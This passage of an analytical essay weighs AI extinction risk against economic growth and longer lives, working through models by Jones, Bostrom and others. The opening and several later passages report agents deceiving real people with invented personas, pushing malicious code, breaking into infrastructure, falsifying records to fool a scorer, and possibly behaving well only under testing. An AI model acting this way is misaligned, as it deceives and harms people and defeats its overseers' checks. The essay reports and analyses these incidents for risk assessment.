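The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour the same month in a much smaller test. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

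That means about one in five of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went wrong, but this figure can't be used to estimate how often runs would go wrong in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules, although agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed. The runs weren't independent either. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

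In the most serious case, the agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, so the incident supports the claim that deception can arise because it helps with a task. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because somebody was careful. It also could not tell when the agent knew it was dealing with real people. An agent that lies in what it believes is a game is less alarming than one that knowingly lies to a real person, but it is still dangerous if it can't tell a game from reality.

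Anthropic's assessments of its own models became less reassuring over the same period. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that models the company had deployed by the summer of 2025 would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, repeated the company's "very low" rating for another model, Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by mid-August Anthropic had raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

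The change is in the direction safety-first writers would expect, and a company has little commercial reason to make its products sound more dangerous. But the rating covers current systems. Someone can consistently think that today's models carry a low risk and superintelligence would carry a very high one.

Deliberate misuse is another possible route to catastrophe, and the best experiment on it was more reassuring. In a randomised trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory work in biology, some with help from AI models of mid-2025 and some without. Of those with AI help, 5.2 percent completed the work, against 6.6 percent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only about four people with AI help and five without it succeeded, so the trial was too small to rule out even a doubling of the success rate. It is decent evidence that those models didn't turn beginners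 into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence about trained biologists or newer models. It has no bearing on whether an AI system might pursue goals of its own.

### The accelerationist replies

Accelerationists often object that nobody can test the prediction of catastrophe. Safety-first writers count bad behavior by AI systems as confirmation, and if systems behave well, they can suspect them of hiding their intentions. The complaint is fair, because anyone who reasons like this can't be proved wrong until it is too late to matter. But the argument does lead to predictions about weaker systems. It implies that more capable agents will cheat in more ambitious ways without being told to, and will sometimes conceal it. This prediction could have failed, but it held in July 2026. Safety-first writers should also say what evidence would lower their estimates of the risk. A good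 candidate would be a run of increasingly capable systems that broke the rules less and less often, even with the safeguards off.

The absence of a disaster so far is only weak evidence that AI is safe. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to carry no risk of catastrophe or a 5 percent risk each year. After three years without a catastrophe, they should lower their estimate of the chance that the danger is real from 50 percent to about 46 percent. If the danger comes only from systems much more capable than today's, they shouldn't lower it at all.

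Haggstrom argues that people might also fail to recognise dangerous capability when it arrives, because a misaligned superintelligence might conceal its abilities. He was responding to Amodei's remark, on Patel's podcast, that everyone in Washington would know if somebody had "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The falsified transcripts make Haggstrom's argument somewhat more plausible, although the agents that falsified them were trying to look successful rather than weak.

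The reply that developers find and fix faults has better evidence, much of it from OpenAI's account of the break-in. The company hadn't applied the safeguards that protect its public products. When it later tested the behaviour with the instructions and controlling software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in the best case, by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These large improvements came from methods the company largely already had.

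But OpenAI measured them after the event, when it knew what to look for. A hundredfold reduction may also be less than it sounds when a company runs very large numbers of agents. If safeguards cut the share of agents that misbehave from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, a batch of 30,000 would still contain about three. A single agent started the main message board in July, and hundreds of others joined it.

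Safeguards also have to improve at least as fast as the systems they restrain. The commentator Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that alignment methods are getting better but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk is rising even though no disaster has happened. The change in Anthropic's rating fits this view, but a single change is weak evidence of a trend. The dispute is about whether alignment methods or capabilities are improving faster, and people could measure this better, for example by running the same tests on each new generation of models.

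Accelerationists also argue that AI reduces other dangers, such as pandemics, so slowing it leaves people exposed to them for longer. This is plainly true of some AI, but Scher and colleagues would keep today's applications available and exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Accelerationists therefore have to argue that superintelligence itself would remove more danger than it creates. Suppose all other threats together carried a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year. Ten years of delay would then expose people to a risk of about 1 percent, which would be worth accepting if the delay cut the risk of extinction from AI from 10 percent to 5, but not if it left that risk unchanged.

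### Why the estimates differ so much

Scher and colleagues collected several well-known estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. The figures look comparable but answer different questions.

| Source of the estimate | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Near certainty | Human extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods |
| Amodei, 2023 | 10 to 25 percent | Something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation |
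| Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI scientist, 2023 | 20 percent | AI turning out to be catastrophic |
| A survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 2023 | 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance | An outcome at least as bad as human extinction |

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that someone builds superintelligence, whereas Amodei and Bengio don't state that condition. Amodei's figure isn't an estimate of extinction, because a civilisational catastrophe could leave many survivors. The survey's 38 percent is the easiest figure to misread. It is the share of respondents who put the chance at 10 percent or more, so most put it lower. Scher and colleagues want a halt and chose estimates that support one, so their selection doesn't show how low other experts' estimates are.

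Even when people answer the same question, their disagreements about each step multiply. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps: someone builds a sufficiently capable system, the system pursues an unintended goal, and people fail to stop it. Someone who gives each step a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at about 73 percent. Someone who gives each step 30 percent arrives at 2.7 percent. Because their estimates differ by a factor of three at each step, their final estimates differ by a factor of 27.

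The 2026 incidents bear mostly on the second step, since agents pursued aims that nobody had given them. They bear much less on the third, because people stopped those agents. A reader who trusts theory more than experience will not expect that success to carry over to superintelligence, while someone who shares Amodei's distrust of theory will give it more weight. Neither has data from a system that people could not stop, so much of the gap between their estimates comes from judgement rather than measurement.

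## How much extinction risk economic growth could justify

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree on how much danger would be acceptable. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, 2024), the economist Charles Jones uses two small models to compare faster growth with the risk of human extinction. He looks for the risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which the benefits of AI would still be worth having. Jones wanted to find out which assumptions matter most, and he calls the yearly risks in his first model "completely made up".

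### What money is worth compared with life

Utility is economists' measure of how good a year of someone's life is. Jones assumes it depends only on how much the person consumes. An extra $1,000 does more for someone living on $5,000 a year than for someone living on $500,000, and the curvature parameter γ (gamma) measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption rises. If γ is 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility can rise without limit. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, so utility can never rise above a ceiling.

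The formulas for these two cases are:

γ = 1: u(c) = ū + log c

γ = 2: u(c) = ū − 1/c

Here c is consumption, with the American average today set at 1, and log is the natural logarithm. Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū determines how much better being alive is.

Jones sets ū using the value that Americans put on their own lives, which is typically about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. He writes this ratio as

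v(c) = u(c) / (u'(c) × c)

where u'(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption. To make v equal 6 today, ū has to be 6 under log utility and 7 if γ is 2. An average American with a γ of 2 therefore has a utility of 6 now and could never have more than 7, however rich they became. Unlimited wealth would add only a sixth to the value of a year of their life.

### How long to run the AI

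In the first model, a single planner decides for everyone how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everybody. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which any survivors consume the same amount forever. The planner chooses T to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

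where the first part is the chance of survival, the second is the utility of the survivors and c₀ is consumption today. Running the AI slightly longer costs δ × u(c) in expected utility and gains g × c × u'(c). The planner should stop when the two are equal, which happens when v(c) = g/δ.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. The ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is then 10, and the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption instead of six.

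Under log utility, v(c) is 6 + log c, so log c has to reach 4, which means consumption has to rise about 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or about 67 percent, so the planner accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction. For comparison, American output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

If γ is 2, v(c) is 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption is 11/7, or 1.57 times today's level. This planner, who differs from the other planner only in how much they value being very rich, stops after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4 percent risk.

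At a yearly risk of 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so neither planner would use AI at all. The same is true at any yearly risk above about 1.67 percent. Under log utility, the best policy therefore changes from 40 years of AI to none if the yearly risk rises by two-thirds of a percentage point, and nobody can measure the risk that precisely.

The first model also overstates the case for AI, because consumption doesn't grow when the AI is off. If consumption would instead grow by 2 percent a year without AI, then AI adds only 8 percentage points, and extinction destroys a future that was going to improve anyway. How long the planner would run the AI now depends on the discount rate, the rate at which the planner marks down future welfare. With log utility and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, a planner who discounts at 4 percent would run the AI for 15 years instead of 40, while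 one who discounts at 1 percent would never turn it on.

### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones uses a second model to calculate the highest extinction risk at which adopting AI would be worthwhile. The model includes ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. The planner must either adopt AI permanently or never adopt it, and any extinction happens immediately. Without AI, 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The planner discounts the future at 1 percent a year after allowing for births.

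| γ | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2, infinite consumption raises the cutoff only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent, because utility can't go above 7 and ordinary growth would eventually bring it most of the way to that limit. If utility is exactly logarithmic, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this implication unappealing, and it is a good reason to doubt that log utility describes how much extinction risk people should accept.

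Halving the death rate has a much larger effect because it adds years of life, and extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does. With a 1 percent discount rate and a 1 percent death rate, a lifetime of constant utility is worth 1/0.02, or 50 times one year's utility. If the death rate falls to 0.5 percent, it is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 times. A planner who cared only about this gain would accept up to a 25 percent chance of extinction, whatever the value of γ. A summary of Jones's 2023 lecture for Markus' Academy, a Princeton lecture series, describes this as trading "lives vs lives" instead of lives against consumption.

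This supports Andreessen's argument about lives saved better than anything in his manifesto does. Several of the risk estimates that Scher and colleagues collected lie between 4.9 and 29 percent, so someone with a γ of 2 who believes one of those estimates might accept the gamble for longer lives but not for greater wealth.

But Jones attributes the whole improvement in health to the dangerous AI. If safer systems could achieve half of that improvement, reducing the death rate to 0.75 percent, the cutoff for the dangerous AI would fall from 29 percent to about 18 percent. If they could achieve all of it, the cutoff would be about 4 percent. The argument for taking a large risk therefore depends on whether superintelligence could provide cures that safer AI could not.

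Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk. Jones lowers the discount rate, after allowing for births, from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. With infinite consumption and a γ of 2, the cutoff falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 percent.

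I wouldn't put much weight on the 91 percent cutoff. Once deaths are included, the planner discounts the future at 0.55 percent a year without AI and 0.05 percent with it, so a constant stream of utility is worth eleven times as much with AI. A slightly different discount rate would change that ratio a lot. Jones also holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In another of his examples, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. With no discounting, the cutoff in that example is 50 percent, which is still very high.

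AI might also raise the number of births, which counts in its favour if creating extra people is a benefit. harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, assumes that AI doubles population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, which raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 52 percent. If the model also assumes strongly diminishing returns to population, the acceptable risk falls to 8 percent. harsimony remarks that a more reasonable e/acc movement could use this kind of argument. The movement would need to defend the view that creating additional people can compensate for risking the lives of existing people, which many people reject.

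### Whose lives, and whose gamble

Jones's cutoffs depend heavily on the value of a year of life. Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask a similar question in *The Economics of p(doom)* and reach a much more cautious answer ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). If AI raises growth to 30 percent, with a discount rate of 3 percent and a curvature of 1.5, their planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. The paper's text gives this figure as 0.0028 percent, but the accompanying table gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28 percent.

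The result is so low because they don't match their utility function to the value people put on their own lives. Their table implies that a year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption, or about $17 million for an average American. If a year of life is instead worth six years' consumption, with everything else unchanged, the cutoff rises to about 16 percent. This makes their figure poor evidence for very strict limits on AI, but it doesn't show that Jones's figure is right. His value of life comes from choices about small risks to individuals, and nobody has observed what people would pay to prevent everyone's death.

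Growiec and Prettner also calculate how far away certain extinction would have to be for their planner to accept it in exchange for rapid growth until then. At the same settings, it would have to be at least 196 years away. With log utility, 42 years would be enough. Few parents would agree to certain extinction in 42 years, however rich their children became in the meantime. At a 3 percent discount rate, welfare 196 years from now counts for less than a three-hundredth as much as the same welfare today, so these results are not a suitable guide for someone who thinks future people matter as much as present ones.

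Jones also treats extinction as equivalent to the same number of separate deaths. His planner considers a 10 percent chance that everyone dies no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person faces a 10 percent chance of dying either way. But in the second case, nine-tenths of humanity would survive to have children and continue the work of those who died. Jones accepts that many people see a difference and that counting it could lead to lower cutoffs. Someone who thinks extinction is twice as bad as the separate deaths would halve his figures.

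The formula values death at zero and makes the value of a year of life depend on income. If γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. The formula therefore implies that anyone living on less would be better off dead. Many people live on less and plainly disagree. Jones notes that there are reasons to doubt very low values of v, but this problem matters more for extinction than for most uses of the formula, because extinction would kill the poor too.

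Under the same formula, poorer people accept more risk. In the first model, with a γ of 2 and a 1 percent yearly risk, someone who consumes $20,000 a year would want to run the AI for about 11 years and accept an 11 percent chance of extinction. Someone who consumes $80,000 would never want to turn it on. This may partly explain why a comfortable person and a poor one could disagree about AI even if they agreed on the risk. But the poorer person's choice makes sense only if their own consumption grows, and Jones assumes everyone's consumption grows at the same rate.

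This reasoning implies that the wealthy heads of AI companies should be among the most cautious people, but Growiec and Prettner suspect the opposite. They expect a few political leaders or chief executives to decide for everyone, and they think these people's careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. Such leaders may also expect a larger share of the gains than the average person in Jones's model receives, or believe that a rival would build the system anyway. Jones's planner has no rivals and counts everyone's death equally, so a risk cutoff that is right for the planner doesn't show that a company is right to proceed.

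Jones's models also have no term for who holds power. People in them either die or live with the benefits, so a permanent dictatorship with high consumption counts as a complete success. Suppose adopting AI carried a 10 percent chance of a rich world in which people had no say and their lives were worth half as much to them. With a γ of 2 and no improvement in health, that chance would outweigh the benefits of 10 percent growth even if there were no risk of extinction.

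### If waiting makes AI safer

The planner in the second model has to accept AI now or give it up forever, and Jones acknowledges that a delay might be better if it allowed time to reduce the risk. In his model, a short delay would lose fairly little of AI's benefit. With a γ of 2, growth of 10 percent and an extinction risk of 2 percent, the planner would adopt AI today, but waiting a year would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk to about 1.84 percent. If AI would also halve the death rate, the delay would lose more, and the risk would have to fall to about 1.4 percent.

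The first of these is a modest improvement, so even someone who thinks the gamble is worth taking may have good reason to postpone it. Finding the best time to launch requires a model, such as Bostrom's, in which the danger and the losses from waiting both change from year to year.

### Whether growth itself makes people safer

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) challenges the assumption that growth and survival trade off against each other. It assumes the world is already dangerous, so stopping technological progress would be dangerous too. If the yearly risk depends on the level of technology, faster progress means spending less time at each dangerous level. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage with a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe each year. The total risk would be about 18 percent if the stage lasted 40 years and about 9.5 percent if it lasted 20.

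Growth can also make people more willing to pay for safety. As they become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and the value of their lives, v(c) in Jones's models, rises. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a sensible planner might therefore accept more danger at first and then spend heavily on reducing it. They call the resulting rise and fall in risk an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution can get worse as a country industrialises and improve once it is rich.

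In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. They argue that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Their argument is a strong objection to stopping technological progress altogether. It also makes Jones's second model incomplete, because his planner faces no extinction risk after rejecting AI.

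"Existential Risk and Growth" offers a much weaker argument for speeding up AI than for speeding up economic growth in general. Its result about time spent in danger assumes that every technology relevant to the risk advances faster, including the protective ones. The 2024 version says that the result doesn't apply if people bring forward some technologies but not others. It gives an example in which safety improves on a fixed schedule and faster technological progress reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. AI could be in a similar position if alignment research needs a certain number of years, however much computing power is available.

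The danger may also come from taking a new step rather than from the time spent after it. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an earlier draft, raised Bostrom's comparison of inventions to balls drawn from an urn, which may contain a black ball that destroys civilisation. Drawing faster only means drawing the black ball sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speed doesn't change the total risk if each experiment is equally dangerous whenever it happens. A first superintelligence looks more like one of these draws than like a long period of danger, at least if Scher and colleagues are right that the first failure could be final. Hurrying would then be harmful if it left less time to find out which inventions are dangerous.

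Advocates of speed have nevertheless adopted the result. A pro-growth newsletter discussed it under the title *AI acceleration* and described acceleration in the subtitle as "the solution to AI risk". Trammell and Aschenbrenner make exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where speed adds to the danger. A race in which companies ignore the risk they impose on everyone else could fall under both exceptions.

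### How much to spend on safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will develop AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. The paper begins with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 percent of its output, mostly through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person.

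How much of that to spend depends on what the money can achieve. Jones supposes that AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction over the next ten years, that people could eliminate at most half of this risk, and that spending an entire year's output would eliminate half of the avoidable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. For the United States, that is more than $13,000 per person each year. The calculation gives no weight to future generations, and counting as many future people as are alive today raises the best spending rate to 29.5 percent.

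Nobody knows whether safety spending is close to this effective, so Jones repeated the calculation ten million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of cases and zero in 33 percent. Spending is a waste if the risk is very small or if money does little to reduce it. Under his main assumptions about effectiveness, for example, a 0.1 percent risk would justify no spending.

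These percentages describe the ranges Jones chose, so they don't mean there is a 65 percent chance that large spending is right. Still, one strength of his argument is that it doesn't require a high estimate of the risk or any concern for distant generations. An accelerationist who puts the danger at 1 percent would need to explain why safety research can't reduce it much.

The companies have less reason to pay than the public does, since most of the people a catastrophe would kill are neither their owners nor their customers. Jones concludes that the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, describes the aim as moving money from the AI race to safety research. A chip tax could also slow the race by making training more expensive.

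Most of what Americans "spent" on Covid was economic activity they gave up. By the same accounting, growth given up by slowing AI is spending on safety. A compute limit that cost 1 percent of output a year would then be a better choice than a research programme of the same cost only if it reduced the risk more.

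## How long to wait: the deaths a delay costs and the risk it removes

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs these deaths against the safety that waiting might add. Buterin compared two dates for AGI that are four years apart. At the current rate, about 248 million people would die in that time, or 3 percent of the world's population.

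Suppose a successful superintelligence would end all such deaths on the day it arrived. A four-year delay would then save as many lives as it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by about three percentage points. A smaller cut is enough if the risk starts high, because some people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. A 10 percent risk would have to fall to 7.2 percent, but a 50 percent risk only to 48.5 percent.

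This way of counting favours speed. No treatment would reach everyone at once, and many of the people who die in the next four years will be old. If AI would have given each of them only ten more years, the delay would mean that 3 percent of people lose ten years of life, whereas in an extinction the average person would lose about 40. A reduction in risk of less than one percentage point would then be enough to justify the delay. The harm from waiting therefore depends heavily on how long AI could make people live, and Bostrom assumes a very long time.

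### Whether to launch at all

Some safety-first writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because someone who declines to play roulette is safe. He compares it instead to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease, who can expect to live several more months without the operation. Before agreeing to it, a sensible patient would ask whether a better surgeon will be available soon and how dangerous it is to wait.

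Doing nothing is fatal in both cases. But the surgical patient has months to live, while the average person in Bostrom's calculations has 40 years, which is plenty of time to look for a safer approach. A failed operation also kills only the patient, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill everyone.

Bostrom's simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, and stays there. People would then live about 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy, adjusted for quality of life, if

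x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where x is the risk of extinction, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If quality stays the same, the cutoff is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If AI raises life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the cutoff is 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also becomes twice as good.

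The 97 percent cutoff assumes that a year of life in the distant future is as valuable as one next year. If people discount future years at 3 percent, a rate Bostrom uses later in the paper, the cutoff falls to 44 percent. Most of Jones's cutoffs are also far below 97 percent, partly because his planner discounts the future.

An average also hides who gains. Suppose only a tenth of people received the treatment and everyone else lived as long as before. Life expectancy after a successful launch would average 176 years, and the cutoff would still be 77 percent, even though nine in ten people would risk their lives and gain no extra years.

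In a discussion of the paper, Bostrom said the model is meant to show only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97 percent under its assumptions, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. A critic had pointed out that the same formula would justify killing 97 percent of people, chosen at random, so that the rest could live 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected numbers match, and that such a lottery would produce very unequal outcomes. The critic also noted that about 250 million people would survive the lottery, whereas a failed launch would leave nobody. Bostrom's replies are reasonable, but they don't answer this second point, which also applies to Jones's planner.

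### When the risk is low enough

The choice between now and never leaves out the possibility of waiting for safety research. Bostrom therefore lets the risk of a failed launch start at p₀ and fall at a steady rate k. If the launch happens after t years, the average person can expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt)) / m₁

years. The first part counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

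(m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀)

Waiting another year lowers people's overall risk of dying only above this level, because below it they are more likely to die of ordinary causes during the wait than to be saved by the extra research.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent of its current level each year. The continuous rate k is then 0.105, and m₀ is 1/40, or 0.025. The best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 19 percent, after 9.4 years. The table in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the same wait. (Another entry in that table looks like a misprint. For a 95 percent risk falling by 1 percent a year it gives 14.3 years, where the formula gives about 31.)

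The best wait is longest when research lowers the risk at a moderate rate, or when the starting risk is extremely high. If the 50 percent risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the best policy is to launch at once, because waiting achieves so little. If it falls by half each year, the best wait is 3.9 years.

The weakest input is the death rate. Bostrom subtracts the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73 and rounds the result to 40 years. He then assumes that people die at a constant rate of one in 40 each year. That would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual 62 million (170,000 a day, or about 0.75 percent of the population each year). His assumption gets the average remaining life roughly right but has far too many people die early, which makes waiting look much worse than it is.

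Bostrom doesn't test this assumption against the number of daily deaths. At a death rate of 0.75 percent, the best time to launch in the worked case is after about 20 years instead of nine, when the risk has fallen to 6 percent. But 0.75 percent is too low for a wait that long, because the people alive today would be getting older. The formula uses the death rate at the time of launch, and if that had risen to 1 percent, the best wait would be about 17 years. Correcting the death rate therefore nearly doubles the wait, even if future generations are given no weight and AI is no more dangerous than assumed.

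Bostrom then discounts future years at 3 percent, assumes that life is twice as good after a successful launch, and allows for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. The table shows his results for a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, using the death rate he assumes.

| What the calculation includes | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
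| 3 percent discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good after success | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Discounting, better life and risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of centuries of extra life but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. It can shorten the wait if life would become much better after a launch, because an impatient person wants those improvements sooner. Even an enormous improvement can't make an immediate launch best at every level of risk, because a larger benefit also makes it more worthwhile to reduce the risk of losing it.

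Bostrom sets risk aversion with a curvature of 0.26, taken from studies of how people value extra years of life. Someone with this curvature would refuse a coin toss between dying now and doubling their remaining years, but would accept it if winning multiplied those years by slightly more than two and a half. A person with 40 years left would accept an even chance of immediate death for an even chance of living about 102 years instead of 40. Many people would surely refuse, and a higher curvature would lengthen the waits.

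The correction to the death rate matters less in these fuller versions, because deaths are no longer the only reason to hurry. With discounting and a better life included, a 50 percent starting risk justifies a wait of about 11 years at the actual death rate, compared with 6.7 years in the table.

No one has measured the rate at which safety research reduces the risk, so none of these figures is a forecast. They are also based on the assumption that the risk falls just because time passes. A year of delay in which researchers lack money, or access to the systems they need to study, would lead to as many deaths as any other year of delay but might reduce the risk very little.

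### Pausing once AGI exists

Bostrom expects research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could study the system itself instead of weaker predecessors and could use it to help them. In his more detailed model, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for just under four months after AGI arrives, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on.

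An early burst of safety progress favours a short pause between building AGI and releasing it widely. If AGI existed today with a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, and safety progress slowed to 5 percent a year after the burst, the best pause would be 1.3 years, and the risk at launch would still be about 26 percent. A pause of 1.3 years appears repeatedly in the results of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* because that is when the burst ends. The results therefore depend largely on a guess about how soon safety researchers would run out of good ideas.

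They also depend on the inflated death rate. With a rate of 0.75 percent and Bostrom's other settings unchanged, the best pause in this example is 6.3 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 20 percent. If the starting risk is 20 percent, the best pause is still 1.3 years, so his case for a short pause is stronger for people who think the danger is moderate.

Bostrom also asks what a planner would do if they could bring AGI forward. In many of his scenarios, they would build it as early as possible and then pause before launching it, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI would otherwise arrive in five years, and the risk of extinction from launching it is 50 percent today and falls by 5 percent a year until then. His planner would build it immediately and launch it after 1.3 years. Compared with letting AGI arrive on schedule and then pausing for the same time, this brings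 the launch forward by five years. That would avoid about 310 million deaths at the world's actual death rate, but raise the risk of extinction from about 20 percent to 26 percent. Counted simply in lives, that is a bad trade. It looks better in Bostrom's model because more people die during the wait in the model and benefits that arrive later are discounted.

Near-AGI systems could also change the death rate before anyone launches a full superintelligence. Bostrom thinks they are more likely to raise it than lower it, since they might help people make biological weapons or start wars, while new medicines take years to test and distribute. But effective treatments for ageing would mean far fewer deaths during a delay. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years. About as many people would die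 during that wait as during a wait of less than ten years today.

Critics fairly complained that Bostrom models progress against ageing without estimating how likely it is. He answered that such progress has been slow so far, but agreed that it would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile. He added that AI short of superintelligence might help, which he sees as another reason to pause late rather than early.

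A planner who can test the system doesn't have to fix a launch date in advance. In Bostrom's version, the planner starts with seven possible levels of risk, from 1 percent to 99 percent, and considers them equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing a test equals its risk at that point. After each result, the planner revises their estimate of the risk and either launches the system or keeps working.

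Such tests are good at exposing very dangerous systems. If a system's risk is equally likely to be 5 or 80 percent, passing one test raises the chance that it is the safer kind from 50 to 83 percent. If the two possible risks are 10 and 20 percent, passing raises that chance only to 53 percent. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait by a year and a half and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the wait by about two years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent.

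In the model, tests can't be fooled, but a real misaligned system that recognised a test could behave well until its release. A string of passes would then make the planner more confident for no good reason. This worry is realistic, because the agents that falsified their records in July 2026 were trying to fool a scorer. Bostrom's own warning is that tests help only if the people deciding on the launch are willing to delay it when the results are bad.

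He also lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, such as starting too early, driving the work into secrecy or never ending. Partly for that reason, he says, his calculations don't support any particular policy by themselves. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leading companies are only a few months apart, which is much less than 1.3 years.

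### Why people would choose different dates

The launch date that is best for the average person is exactly right for few people. If we assume the same 50 percent risk, falling by 10 percent a year, and count only years of life, an 85-year-old with a 10 percent chance of dying each year would do best to wait about four months. A 30-year-old whose yearly risk of death will be about 0.5 percent in their mid-fifties would do best to wait about 24 years. The two could therefore disagree about when to launch even if they agreed on every fact about AI.

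Bostrom adds that people who are ill, poor or unhappy have less to lose and more to gain, so they should generally want an earlier date as well. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical theories do, would usually make the best date earlier.

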